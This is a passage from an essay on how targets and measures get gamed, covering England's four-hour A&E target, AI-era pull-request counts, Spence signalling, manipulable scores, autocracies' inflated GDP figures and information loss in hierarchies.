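English hospitals provide better evidence about the goal itself. From 2001 to 2005 the National Health Service published yearly ratings that gave each hospital trust between zero and three stars. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, describe this as naming and shaming. Their companion paper, *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), calls the wider system one of targets and "terror" and compares it to the Soviet regime. They argue that the system assumed that a part of a service can stand for the whole, and that gaming and measurement problems do not matter. In their data, hospitals' reports of four-hour waits differ from patients' reports, which casts doubt on the second assumption.

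Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, studied how the same four-hour target affected patients. From 2004, hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered this to 95% in 2010. Hospitals had strong reasons to comply. Managers could lose their jobs over poor waiting times. In 2011/12, a hospital that missed the 95% level in a given week paid about $300 for every patient who had waited too long, while hospitals received an average of $140 for treating a patient.

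Gruber and colleagues had no exempt hospitals to compare, because the target applied to the whole country, and no systematic records of waiting times from before 2004. They used the pattern of waiting times instead. Without a target, the number of patients leaving each minute should change smoothly, but the records have a very large spike at four hours. The researchers estimated the smooth curve that would have existed without the target and treated the difference as the target's effect, a method economists call bunching. Affected patients waited 21 minutes less on average, a reduction of 8%. Patients who would have waited more than four hours without the target, but left within four hours because of it, waited 59 minutes less on average.

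Some of what doctors did to achieve this looks like gaming. They ordered more tests and admitted more people to wards. The extra patients used hardly any inpatient care, so hospitals seem to have admitted them mainly to stop the clock. These admissions raised the government's payments to hospitals for inpatients by about 5%.

Yet Gruber and colleagues estimate that the target lowered the affected patients' 30-day mortality by 14% and their one-year mortality by 3%.

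Either the shorter waits or the additional admissions could have saved these patients. To separate the two, Gruber and colleagues compared patients by severity of illness and by how crowded the wards were. The target shortened waits by different amounts depending on severity, but raised admissions about equally. Crowding changed the target's effect on admissions but hardly changed its effect on waits. The fall in deaths varied with severity but not with crowding, which suggests that the shorter waits were responsible. Most of the reduction in deaths also came from conditions known to benefit from rapid treatment.

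The result depends on which patients the staff hurried. If they chose people who were likely to survive anyway, the group that left before four hours would look healthier, and the target would seem to save lives even if it had no effect on survival. Gruber and colleagues found little meaningful difference between the hurried patients and the others in the characteristics they could observe. Doctors can see more about a patient than the researchers could, so they may still have chosen healthier patients.

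Falsified waiting times are less of a problem for the mortality result than for the estimated reduction in waits. Staff who recorded 3 hours 58 minutes for a patient who left after 4 hours 20 would have added to the spike and made that estimate too large. But they could not have changed the death data, which Gruber and colleagues took from official mortality statistics. If hospitals had met the target only by falsifying times, it is hard to see why deaths would have fallen most among the patients whose recorded waits fell most.

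In a separate analysis of five million British hospital admissions from 2016 to 2018, the death rate was significantly higher among patients who had waited more than five hours (Scimex, *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die*). This correlation would be weak evidence by itself, because crowded hospitals may have both long waits and worse care, but it agrees with the four-hour study.

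In the small model's terms, hospitals did both real work, by treating people faster, and gaming, by admitting them to stop the clock. The waiting-time figures probably overstated the improvement, and the gaming cost public money, but the outcome the target was meant to improve did get better. Gruber and colleagues judge that the target saved lives at a reasonable cost despite distorting medical decisions. This is the best evidence that a target can be gamed and still succeed. It does not show that targets usually work, and waiting time has an advantage over many measures because shortening it is itself part of the treatment for some patients.

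The estimate also covers only the pressure around the four-hour mark, given the computers, staff and procedures that hospitals already had. It omits any good or harm from reorganising emergency departments in the first place. A time limit also gives staff little reason to hurry a patient who has already exceeded it. In *The four-hour A&E target is a sham*, a newspaper column, the doctor Galloway alleges that hospitals are still gaming the figures and leaving the sickest patients at risk. The column is opinion, not a study, but deaths could fall among the patients hurried by the target even if those who had already waited far longer were neglected.

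### Counting code

Software companies now face the same problem with measures of programming, because AI tools have made code much easier to produce. Developers usually submit their work as pull requests, which are packages of changes that a colleague reviews before merging them into the product. The number of merged pull requests is a convenient measure of output, but a developer could game it, for example by splitting one change into three.

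*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a medium-sized software company that made this number a target. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

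Most of the gain in output came after each developer had started using the AI tools, and it grew over the following months. Output rose by only about 10% when the target was announced, which is when developers who were gaming it would probably have begun, whether or not they used AI. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, whereas splitting work to raise the count would have made pull requests smaller. New features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests as a whole, so developers had not padded the count with routine maintenance. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

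These checks make widespread gaming unlikely, but some are weaker than they look. AI tools produce long code as easily as short code, so a larger pull request is no longer good evidence of more work. The additional bug fixes may have repaired old faults or faults in the new AI-written code, and He and colleagues could not tell which. They say that none of their checks measures what the added code accomplishes.

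The size of AI's effect is also uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools. The main estimate is that AI had raised a developer's output to about 1.5 times its earlier level, at the level of use in April 2026. Two alternative methods that allow for staggered adoption gave average increases of only about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think those methods understate a gain that grows with use.

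Much of the burden fell on code review, which the target did not count. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to about 84%. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey and interview study of developers, found no support for the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of keeping up with the volume.

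Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this sort of neglect when a company rewards writing code but not reviewing it. But overload alone would have the same effect on reviewers who cared nothing about the target. There is also no clear evidence that thinner review did harm. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers followed AI-written changes with bug fixes no more often than with new features. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that such figures miss many defects and don't show whether the code became harder to maintain.

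Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, compared measures at different stages of production. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Developers who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), worked on 50% more projects and issued only 30% more releases (packaged versions for users).

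They attribute this to the other parts of the job that people still have to do, such as reviewing changes and managing releases, for which more code is a poor substitute. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between code and this work, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. In the standard formula, if code and human work had equal weight at some stage, doubling the code would raise that stage's output by about 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

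A release is also only a step towards the goal, since someone has to want the software. Demirer and colleagues also examined four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any. The additional apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them, and the data could not show which explanation was right.

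He and colleagues looked for gaming and found evidence against it, while Demirer and colleagues were not studying a target. The results from Demirer and colleagues still show how far a measure can move without anyone trying to deceive. A manager who counted commits would think these developers were producing 2.8 times as much as before, while one who counted releases would put it at 1.3 times. A manager who began rewarding commits now would be relying on a relation between code and finished software that AI tools have already changed.

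Some companies have made using AI a requirement. He and colleagues mention Shopify, which called effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and Coinbase, which dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. Neither example shows that staff gamed the requirement or that the company scored them on how much they used AI. Such a score would be a much worse measure than merged code. At the company with the doubling target, monthly spending on one AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, about twenty times as much, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7 times. The company placed no limit on this spending. If it had also rewarded spending, a developer could have raised the score by leaving an AI agent running on work that nobody needed. In the small model, spending would therefore have a very high k, and the best reward for it would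 be close to zero.

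## What makes a behaviour hard to fake

A measure is more reliable when it is harder to raise for people who lack the quality it stands for. Spending on AI tools does not meet this condition, because an idle developer can run up a large bill as easily as a busy one. The American economist Michael Spence worked out the condition in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), a paper on how employers judge applicants they do not know.

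Spence's main example was education. In the simplest version of his model, a degree teaches nothing useful in the job, but it can still be informative if able applicants find it easier to get. Suppose the money and effort a degree takes add up to 2 for an able person and 6 for anyone else. The reward is the extra pay a degree brings.

| Reward | Gain to the able (cost 2) | Gain to the others (cost 6) | Who gets a degree |
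| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −1 | −5 | Nobody |
| 4 | 2 | −2 | Only the able |
| 7 | 5 | 1 | Everyone |

The degree is a *costly signal* because it costs more for people who lack ability. It separates the two groups only if the reward lies between their costs. A behaviour is *hard to fake* when imitating it would cost people who lack the quality more than they would gain. The degree is therefore hard to fake at a reward of 4 but easy to fake at 7, so an organisation can ruin a good signal by raising the reward for it.

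The damage is more gradual if employers adjust what they pay. Suppose half of all applicants are able, and an able worker is worth 7 more to an employer than a less able one. If everyone got a degree, the average graduate would be worth only 3.5 more than a worker known to be less able, so employers would stop paying 7 extra for a degree. The extra pay settles at exactly 6, where the less able do not mind whether they get a degree, and one in six of them does. Six in seven graduates are then able, so the average graduate is worth six sevenths of 7, or 6, more than a worker known to be less able. If an able worker were worth 12 more, the extra pay would fall to 6 only once every less able applicant had a degree, and the degree would then no longer distinguish able applicants from the rest.

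Employers can also respond by requiring two degrees. The costs then double to 4 and 12, and a reward of 7 separates the groups again, but able people now bear twice the cost to prove the same thing. Frankel and Kartik, in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, give a formula for the share of the surplus that signalling uses up when it does separate people. In a class of models where everything responds in constant proportions, the share is B/(B + S). B is the percentage by which the reward rises when others think a person is 1% better, and S is the percentage by which the cost advantage of better people grows with each 1% increase in quality. The share falls as S rises. If B and S both equal 1, signalling uses up half the surplus, but if B is 1 and S is 4, it uses up a fifth.

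### Waste and honesty in animals

Biologists came to a similar idea separately. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed that a peacock's tail is a handicap. He argued that a female can trust it as a sign of strength because it is wasteful, and only a strong male can survive while carrying it. Many biologists doubted this until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in which honest display is stable, provided that displaying harms a weak male more than a strong one, which is close to Spence's condition.

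Dustin Penn and Szabolcs Számadó argued in a 2020 review, *The Handicap Principle*, that biologists had misinterpreted Grafen's model. The model requires that signalling reduce a weak male's fitness more than a strong male's, but it does not show that waste keeps a signal honest.

The degree example supports their point. If a degree cost the able nothing and everyone else 6, only the able would get one for a reward of 4, and nobody would waste anything. The others would be deterred by a cost they never incur. If a degree cost everyone 5, it would be very wasteful and would reveal nothing about ability, since nobody would get one for a reward of 4 and everybody would for a reward of 6. A large toad's deep croak seems to be a natural case of a signal that wastes little, since it takes the large toad little effort and a small toad's body is too small to produce it.

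Managers can make the mistake that Penn and Számadó describe. Staying at the office until nine takes up a good engineer's evening as much as a bad one's, so it is poor evidence of engineering skill. It may be better evidence of commitment, because people also differ in how much they want the reward. If a sacrifice is equivalent to a loss of 5 for everyone, someone who values a place in the group at 8 will make it and someone who values it at 3 will refuse. This is why some groups demand sacrifices as proof of loyalty, including acts that harm other people.

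### Emotions that are hard to feign

The economist Robert Frank applied the idea to emotions in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). In one of his examples, a thief steals a briefcase worth $200, and pursuing the thief would cost the owner $300 in lost earnings. A calculating owner would not give chase, so a thief who knew this could steal safely. An owner with a reputation for rage is a worse target, even though acting on the rage would lose money. Frank argues that a sense of fairness or loyalty can benefit people in the same way, because it makes them more attractive partners.

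This works only if others can see the disposition and people without it cannot easily fake it. Frank points to signs that most people cannot control well, such as blushing and the movement of certain facial muscles. He later ran an experiment with Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan in which strangers talked for half an hour and then played a one-off game where each could cooperate or cheat. The players predicted one another's choices better than chance.

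People are much worse at spotting particular lies. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled about 200 studies in 2006 and found that people correctly told lies from truths 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Half an hour of conversation probably reveals more than the short recordings that many of those studies used. But an interviewer's sense of a candidate's sincerity is still a weak signal, and a practised candidate can weaken it further.

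### Where the cost of faking comes from

Some behaviours are hard to fake because they require the quality being judged. A violinist who plays a difficult concerto well at an audition must be able to play well, whatever their motive. But a performance shows only the abilities it requires. The Texarkana pupils could pass their test without the general knowledge it was supposed to sample.

Faking also becomes harder when someone with no stake in the result keeps the record, because the faker must corrupt or deceive that person as well. English hospital staff could manipulate their own waiting-time records, but not the official mortality statistics. The protection disappears if the record-keeper acquires a stake, for instance by depending on the people being measured for future business.

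A behaviour is also harder to fake when it leaves many traces that have to agree over a long time. A firm with a real customer gets invoices, payments, delivery notes and matching tax returns as by-products of doing business, but a firm that invents a customer has to fake them all, year after year. If each false trace has an independent 10% chance of giving the fraud away, ten of them will all go undetected only about 35% of the time. The gains in Chicago's cheating classrooms failed this test of consistency, because they did not last into the next year.

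A behaviour can also be hard to fake because the agent would bear the consequences of faking it. Suppose a sound used car has a 10% chance of needing a $5,000 repair within a year, and a bad one a 60% chance. A one-year warranty then costs the seller of a sound car $500 on average and the seller of a bad one $3,000. If buyers will pay $1,000 more for a car with a warranty, only the seller of the sound car gains by offering one. The warranty therefore meets Spence's condition, unless the seller can close the business before the repairs fall due.

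Finally, a behaviour may be hard to fake because the agent cannot predict the check. Drug testers in sport visit athletes without warning because an athlete who knows the date can stop taking a drug in time to pass. Surprise visits mean that an athlete who is doping has to be ready for a test every day, which takes a clean athlete no preparation.

When a signal becomes harder to fake, people trust it more and may attach higher stakes to it. *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, by Gans and Kominers, shows in a model that making a measure partly less gameable can therefore increase gaming. This happens if the measure determines a price, such as a wage or a loan rate, and most of its variation already comes from gaming. Trust in the measure then rises faster than the opportunity to game it falls. Gaming does not increase in this way when the measure only ranks people for a fixed number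 of places.

### When some people are better at gaming

Under Spence's condition, the people who have the quality can send the signal most easily. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) drops that condition and lets people differ in two ways. A person's *natural action* is what they would do if they had no reason to impress anyone. Their *gaming ability* determines how easily they can go beyond it. A high score may then come from an able person or from a skilled gamer, and the two become harder to tell apart as the stakes rise.

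The mechanism is easiest to see in the version that Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, use, where a person's score is

x = η + mβγ.

Here η is the natural action, γ is gaming ability, β is how strongly the reward depends on the score, and m is how easy the score is to manipulate in general. In an example with m = 1, Ann has a natural action of 10 and no gaming ability, while Ben has a natural action of 8 and a gaming ability of 4. Ann leads by 10 to 8 with no reward and by 10 to 9 at β = 0.25, but Ben leads by 12 to 10 at β = 1. If both had a gaming ability of 4, their scores would rise equally and Ann would stay ahead at any level of reward. In this model, gaming makes scores less informative only because people differ in how much they game.

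Suppose now that natural action and gaming ability are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. An employer wants each person's reward to match η and sets it at βx plus a constant. The constant can correct for the average amount of gaming, which leaves an average squared error of

(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The first term is the loss from giving too little weight to real differences between people. The second is the loss from rewarding gaming.

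| Weight on the score, β | Share of the variation in scores that comes from η | Average squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | 74% | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 68% | 0.32 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 |

A naive employer studies scores from before there was any reward, finds that they equal η, and sets β, the weight on scores, at 1. People respond by gaming their scores, and the rewards end up as inaccurate as if the employer had ignored the scores. If the employer keeps re-estimating and adjusting, β settles at 0.68, the weight that fits the data it produces. Frankel and Kartik prove that the employer should set β even lower, because the reduction in gaming is worth more than the information lost. The best weight in this example is 0.59.

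When the employer gives the scores the lower weight of 0.59, they become informative enough to justify a weight of 0.74, so the employer will always be tempted to rely on them more. Frankel and Kartik point out that a bank that deliberately underused credit scores would lose out to its rivals, so keeping the weight low may require a regulator or an agreement among banks. They also find that showing people's actions to more observers can make the information worse for those who already had it. For example, if landlords start to consult credit scores, borrowers have more reason to manage their scores, and banks may learn less from them.

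Evidence from Brazil goes against the main prediction, that higher stakes make scores less informative. *Stakes and Signals*, a working paper, uses a natural experiment in which similar students took the same standardised test, some for a low-stakes assessment of their school and others for admission to the country's top universities. The gap between richer and poorer students was wider when the stakes were high, which fits the idea that wealthy families paid for preparation. Yet the higher stakes also made scores more informative about how students later did at university.

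One possible reason is that students with nothing at stake do not try hard, so their scores partly reflect boredom. Another is that whatever helps people prepare for a test, including money, also helps them at university. In the model, gaming ability is unrelated to what the evaluator wants, but the two may have been related here. The prediction is most reliable when gaming ability has little to do with the goal.

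### Official growth figures and light at night

Governments also differ in how freely they can exaggerate economic growth. Every government would like to report strong growth, and most produce their own figures. In a democracy, opposition parties, journalists and courts can challenge a false figure, but an autocracy has few such checks. If autocracies exaggerate more, official growth figures partly reflect how free a government is to exaggerate.

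Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces, with the light that satellites record at night. Growing economies generally give off more light, and governments do not keep the satellite record. Martinez asked whether the same growth in light goes with more reported GDP growth in less democratic countries. He did not assume that light tracks output perfectly, or equally well in every country.

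The regression has the form

ln GDP = a × ln(light) + b × autocracy + c × autocracy × ln(light) + country effects + year effects.

The country effects absorb lasting differences, such as a habit of lighting streets brightly, and the year effects absorb changes common to all countries, such as a new satellite. The coefficient c is zero if light and reported GDP move together in the same way under every regime. Martinez found that c was positive, and estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the paper, the data cover 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, and a true growth rate of 2% would appear as 2.7%.

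An earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez, 2017), tests whether something other than exaggeration explains the gap, such as autocracies' economies producing less light as they grow. None of the explanations it tests accounts for the gap, including differences in industry, urbanisation, access to electricity and the competence of statistical offices. The timing of the gap is stronger evidence of exaggeration. It was larger in the year before an election and in years of low growth, when governments had more reason to exaggerate. Among poor countries that had qualified for grants and cheap loans from the International Development Association, it appeared only after their incomes passed the limit and they no longer had a reason to look poor.

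The gap also depended on whether outsiders could check the figures. Martinez found it in investment and government spending, which rely on the government's own estimates, but not in exports, imports or private consumption. Trading partners keep their own trade records, and household surveys give some check on consumption. Different lighting habits would not easily explain this pattern.

That draft covers 1992 to 2008 and gives a somewhat lower estimate of the exaggeration. Correcting for it changes the ranking of countries considerably. The 20 fastest-growing countries in the official figures include only four that Freedom House, an American organisation, classed as free. After the correction, the top 20 includes nine.

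The correction for China is the most disputed. It lowers China's total growth over those 16 years from a factor of more than 3.3 to a little under 2.5. Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin (2018), in *China's GDP Growth May be Understated*, also used night lights but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used them to weight various Chinese economic indicators, and the result was consistent with growth above the official rate. They mainly wanted to know whether the economy had shrunk sharply in late 2015, after Martinez's data end, so both results could be right for their own periods. But light has to be converted into output before it can be compared with an official figure, and researchers can disagree about how to convert it.

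The older satellite series, which Martinez used, also has faults. Gibson, Olivia and Boe-Gibson (2019) note that its images are blurred, its sensors cannot register differences among the brightest places, and its readings are hard to compare over time. Such errors can change an estimate substantially. *Lost in Translation?* (Gibson, Alimi and Boe-Gibson, 2025) reports that the association between night lights and two measures of children's weight was about 1.5 times as large with the older data as with a newer series. Estimates can also depend on the size of the area. *Aggregation Bias in Proxy Measurement* (2026) shows that in Indonesia the estimated response of economic activity to light differs between districts and provinces.

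These faults would create a gap between autocracies and democracies only if they affected the two differently. Martinez reports that his result holds after adjusting for changes of satellite, the brightness limit and how concentrated a country's activity is. The evidence that autocracies exaggerate more seems fairly strong, mostly because of where and when the gap appears, but the figure of 35% is much less certain.

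Night-light data have probably stayed free of manipulation partly because little depends on them. Money and Banking's *Illuminating GDP* suggests that if outsiders were willing to apply a "satellite correction", countries might improve their own reporting. That could well work, but it would also give governments a reason to manipulate the lights. Lighting empty roads all night costs money, so a government would do it only if enough aid or credit depended on the result.

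### Trying to be believed

An honest person who wants to be believed may look for things to do that a liar would not. Some people argue that this is self-defeating. Suppose someone is selling a used car they know is sound. They show the buyer a mechanic's report, chat warmly, and offer the mechanic's phone number when the buyer hesitates. A seller with a bad car would try all of this too, so a careful buyer discounts it. The honest seller then has to push harder, which looks worse.

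On this view, the seller should stop trying to persuade, answer questions truthfully and let the buyer walk away. Behaviour that a dishonest seller would find costly, such as readily mentioning a fault, then comes without effort. The seller has to accept that some buyers will wrongly assume the worst. The argument is Goodhart's law applied to one's own conduct. A dieter who weighs herself each morning before drinking anything may begin to drink less water because it lowers the reading, although she only wanted to be healthy.

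The main reply is that an honest person has more to do than a dishonest one. An honest car seller has to have a good car and make it look good, whereas a dishonest seller only has to make the car look good. Spence's model leaves out this problem because it takes ability as given. Suppose instead that people have to acquire the quality, at a cost of 5, before they can show it at a cost of 2. Honesty then costs 7 in total while faking still costs 6, so a reward of 6.5 makes faking worthwhile but not honesty.

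Whether honest people have an advantage over fakers depends on the signal. Some qualities take almost no extra effort to show once a person has them, but can be hard to fake. For example, a seller who has maintained a car for ten years already has the service records. Warmth and a confident manner, however, take an honest seller about as much effort as a dishonest one, who may also have had more practice.

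People who ignore signals can also give a misleading impression. If every other good candidate dresses formally for an interview, the interviewer may reasonably take a shabby jacket as a bad sign. People can also fake effortlessness. Some very rich families are said to keep their houses and parties carefully plain because display would suggest they had something to prove.

Defenders of the advice answer that it concerns what a person attends to, not how they behave. Someone who follows it still gives off signals, but without trying to. This may be good advice for an honest seller, though the evidence is anecdotal. It is less useful to the buyer, who can't see what the seller is attending to and still has to judge how hard it would have been for someone with a bad car to behave the same way.

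## What happens to information on its way up a hierarchy

The chief executive of a large organisation rarely sees the work being done. Suppose every manager supervises seven people and there are five levels below the top. The lowest level then has 16,807 workers, and a chief executive who spent an entire 40-hour week watching them would have about nine seconds for each. The chief executive therefore judges the work from reports, mostly written by people who also relied on reports.

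Listening to more people does not solve this. Nautilus Institute's *Axiom 6* cites a rule from Downs's *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967): the longer the average message, the fewer people an official can effectively hear from. Managers' understanding also fades. In a model of managerial attention, Halac and Prat describe a chief operating officer who regularly meets the director of a division. The meetings take little effort compared with learning enough about the division to recognise a good decision. The officer keeps that knowledge for a while but loses it as other matters take up their time, and the director cannot directly see when this has happened.

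A count of closed cases can pass through several levels of a hierarchy unchanged, whereas a judgement of how carefully staff handled the cases has to be put into words and shortened at each level. Managers in tall hierarchies therefore have a reason to rely on measures, even poor ones.

### What each level leaves out

In the 1960s the American economists Gordon Tullock, Anthony Downs and Oliver Williamson argued that each level of a hierarchy filters the information it passes on. Tullock was interested in organisations that have no profits or prices to show whether someone's work is worth anything. Supervisors there use flattery, seniority and popularity instead to decide whom to promote, according to *Inside Leviathan*, an Econlib essay on his work. Subordinates then have a reason to do what their supervisors want, and presumably also to leave out of their reports anything their supervisors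 would not like.

Downs (1964), in *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, proposed that officials inevitably distort what they tell their superiors, and that the distortions often accumulate with more levels of hierarchy. The people at the top may then receive a picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already believed. Officials also distort orders on the way down by interpreting them to suit themselves or their sections. Downs offered these as hypotheses in a short summary of a much longer book and gave no data for them.

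In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, Williamson (1967) used the loss that accumulates across levels to explain why firms do not grow without limit. Suppose each manager supervises five people, and each extra level loses 10% of the effort that would have served the firm's goal. Adding a level then multiplies the workforce by 5 but the useful work by only 4.5. The firm also has to pay the additional managers, so at some point another level costs more than it brings in.

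The same arithmetic applies to reports. If each relay keeps 90% of what matters, five relays keep 0.9⁵, or 59%.

| Kept at each relay | After 3 relays | After 5 relays | After 8 relays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 66% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 43% |
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 17% |

Some hierarchies are much taller than this. The Volcker Alliance's *People on People on People* counts seventeen layers of political appointees in the American cabinet departments when John F. Kennedy took office in 1961, and describes a steady thickening since. If a report had to pass through all seventeen layers and kept 90% of its content at each, less than a fifth would reach the top. Governments make mistakes, but they could hardly function on so little information, which suggests that the assumptions behind the calculation are too simple.

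One assumption is that each manager drops a tenth of whatever arrives, regardless of what the previous manager dropped. If every manager instead drops the same tenth, the bad news, the first manager removes it, the later ones have nothing more to remove, and 90% reaches the top. More information gets through this way, but the report is probably worse, because the missing tenth is what the executive most needed to know.

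The calculation also treats distortion as loss, whereas Downs was describing a bias. If five managers in turn each inflate a project's reported progress by 5%, a project that is 60% complete appears 77% complete when the figure reaches the top. An executive who knows that information is missing can ask for more, but has no obvious reason to do so when given a complete but flattering figure.

The arithmetic also assumes that people at the bottom know the facts. *Hierarchy and Information* (Rogger and Somani, 2018) tested this by asking 1,831 Ethiopian officials for basic facts, such as a district's population or the number of children in school, and comparing their answers with official data. The officials worked in 382 organisations, from district offices up to the federal government. Only 22% of the population estimates were within 20% of the census figure, and half were wrong by 50% or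 more.

Officials with real control over local tasks were more accurate than others by about a third of a standard deviation, as one would expect if information is lost on the way up. But in the organisations with the weakest monitoring, district officials knew no more than their colleagues in central government. Removing levels would not help much in those organisations, because the information was never collected.

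### Ways round the chain

The arithmetic also leaves out information that reaches the top by other routes. Suppose the official chain delivers 59% of what matters, and the executive also has outside data, such as customer surveys, that independently cover half of what matters. The outside data then supply half of the missing 41%, so the executive knows about 80% in total. Downs thought that duplicate channels and channels that bypass the middle levels look inefficient but are necessary, because they let executives check how much the official channel distorts.

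In a skip-level meeting, a manager talks to people two or more levels down, so information passes through fewer people. An audit checks the original records. It can also change what people write, because a manager who expects the auditor to find a problem gains less by hiding it. In related work on Williamson's theory, Guillermo Calvo and a co-author showed that loss of control need not limit a firm's size if employees cannot tell when someone is monitoring them.

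Rogger and Somani sent the facts covered by the survey directly to a random group of officials, in a briefing that took the form of an ordinary government circular. These officials' errors were 0.28 standard deviations smaller than those of the others. The whole improvement came from organisations with below-average management, probably because officials in better-run ones already had reason to find things out.

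Bypassing the hierarchy has drawbacks. A manager whose staff talk directly to the top may worry about being replaced by one of them, and may therefore prefer not to hire or train anyone too good. Auditors need supervisors of their own, and Downs proposed as a "law" that any attempt to control one complex organisation tends to generate another. He also expected top officials, who are best placed to order an outside investigation, to fear a thorough one, because they know that much of what happens below them does not serve the organisation's stated goals.

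### Reporting the boss's own opinion

Besides leaving things out or overstating them, a subordinate may report the boss's opinion instead of the facts. Prendergast (1993) showed in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* how a sensible attempt to reward good work can cause this.

Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains the model in plain terms. A boss needs to know some number, and an employee can estimate it more accurately by working harder. The boss also has a rougher estimate. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can only judge the employee's estimate by how close it is to the boss's own.

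Judging an employee's report by how closely it matches the boss's own estimate can work well if the employee has no idea what the boss thinks. The boss's estimate is the truth plus some error, so the employee's best guess at it is an honest estimate of the truth, and a more careful estimate will tend to be closer to the boss's. But an employee who can guess the boss's view has an incentive to shift the report towards it.

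Suppose an engineer calculates that a project will take S = 30 weeks and has picked up a hint that the boss expects H = 20. Let σ² be the variance of the engineer's error, τ² that of the boss's error, and η² that of the hint's error as a guide to the boss's opinion. If the errors are independent and normal, and nobody has any other information, the report that comes closest to the boss's estimate on average is

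[η²S + (σ² + τ²)H] / (σ² + τ² + η²).

If the typical error is 3 weeks for the engineer, 6 for the boss and 6.7 for the hint, the two weights are equal and the engineer should report 25 weeks. If the hint were exact, the engineer should skip the calculation and report 20.

The boss now has a worse basis for a decision. If the engineer honestly reports 30 weeks and the boss's private estimate is 20, the boss should give the engineer's figure four times as much weight and plan for 28. If the engineer reports 25 instead and the boss takes it as honest, the boss will plan for 24, because the boss's own opinion has been counted twice. The closer agreement between the two figures will probably also make the boss more confident.

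Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up such incentives, accepting less effort for the sake of honesty, and that the urge to conform is likely to make decisions more centralised. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, showed that firms don't have to choose, because a suitably designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, can secure both hard work and truthful reports. Conformity is therefore avoidable in theory, but in practice many appraisals are far from an optimal contract and consist only of a supervisor's impression at the end of the year.

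### Influence activities

An employee can also try to change the boss's opinion. Economists call effort spent swaying an evaluator instead of doing the work an *influence activity*, a term from Paul Milgrom and John Roberts. Their 1990 paper, *Bargaining costs, influence costs, and the organization of economic activity*, treats the resulting costs as a drawback of central authority in general. Once someone has the power to intervene in a decision, others have a reason to lobby them to do so. The organisation loses the time spent lobbying and may end up with a worse decision.

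In a 1988 paper, Milgrom and Roberts considered three ways an organisation could respond: restricting access to decision-makers, changing the criteria for decisions to favour those who do productive work well, or paying people directly to spend their time properly. They found that an efficiently designed organisation would use the payments only as a last resort. Limiting a manager's discretion is most useful where a decision matters a lot to the staff but little to the organisation. If seniority determines who gets the best office, for example, staff have no reason to try to charm their manager into giving it to them.

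Attempts to influence an evaluator are hard to study because employees hide them, and because an employee who is friendly and works hard may not be trying to influence anyone. In *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior*, de Janvry, He and colleagues (2023) addressed this problem by randomising whether employees in China knew who would evaluate them.

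### Who is the evaluator?

The participants were all 3,785 graduates on a government scheme in two Chinese provinces. They worked in rural townships as clerks, primary-school teachers or nurses, on two-year contracts. Most wanted a permanent post afterwards and needed a good evaluation to get one. Each had two supervisors of equal official rank, a party leader and an administrative leader. Both assigned work, but normally only one evaluated the graduate, and the graduate knew which.

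In September 2017 de Janvry and colleagues randomly chose one of each graduate's two supervisors as the evaluator. At the start, they told two-thirds of the graduates who the evaluator was (the *revealed* scheme) and told the other third only that each supervisor had an even chance of being the evaluator (the *masked* scheme). They did not tell the supervisors in either scheme who the evaluator was. In June 2018 they collected assessments from both supervisors and from up to five office colleagues, whose opinions did not count towards promotion.

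Masking halves the expected benefit of an hour spent pleasing only one supervisor, because half the time that supervisor doesn't matter, but an hour spent on work that both supervisors value is worth as much as before.

In the revealed scheme, the evaluator rated the graduate 0.31 points higher on a seven-point scale than the other supervisor did (0.24 standard deviations, from 1,300 graduates with both ratings). The evaluator was chosen at random, so without any influence the two supervisors should have given the same ratings on average. In the masked scheme, with 580 graduates, the difference was −0.10 and not statistically distinguishable from zero. According to the researchers' summary on VoxChina, colleagues in the revealed scheme tended to guess correctly which supervisor would be more positive, although nobody had told them who the evaluator was.

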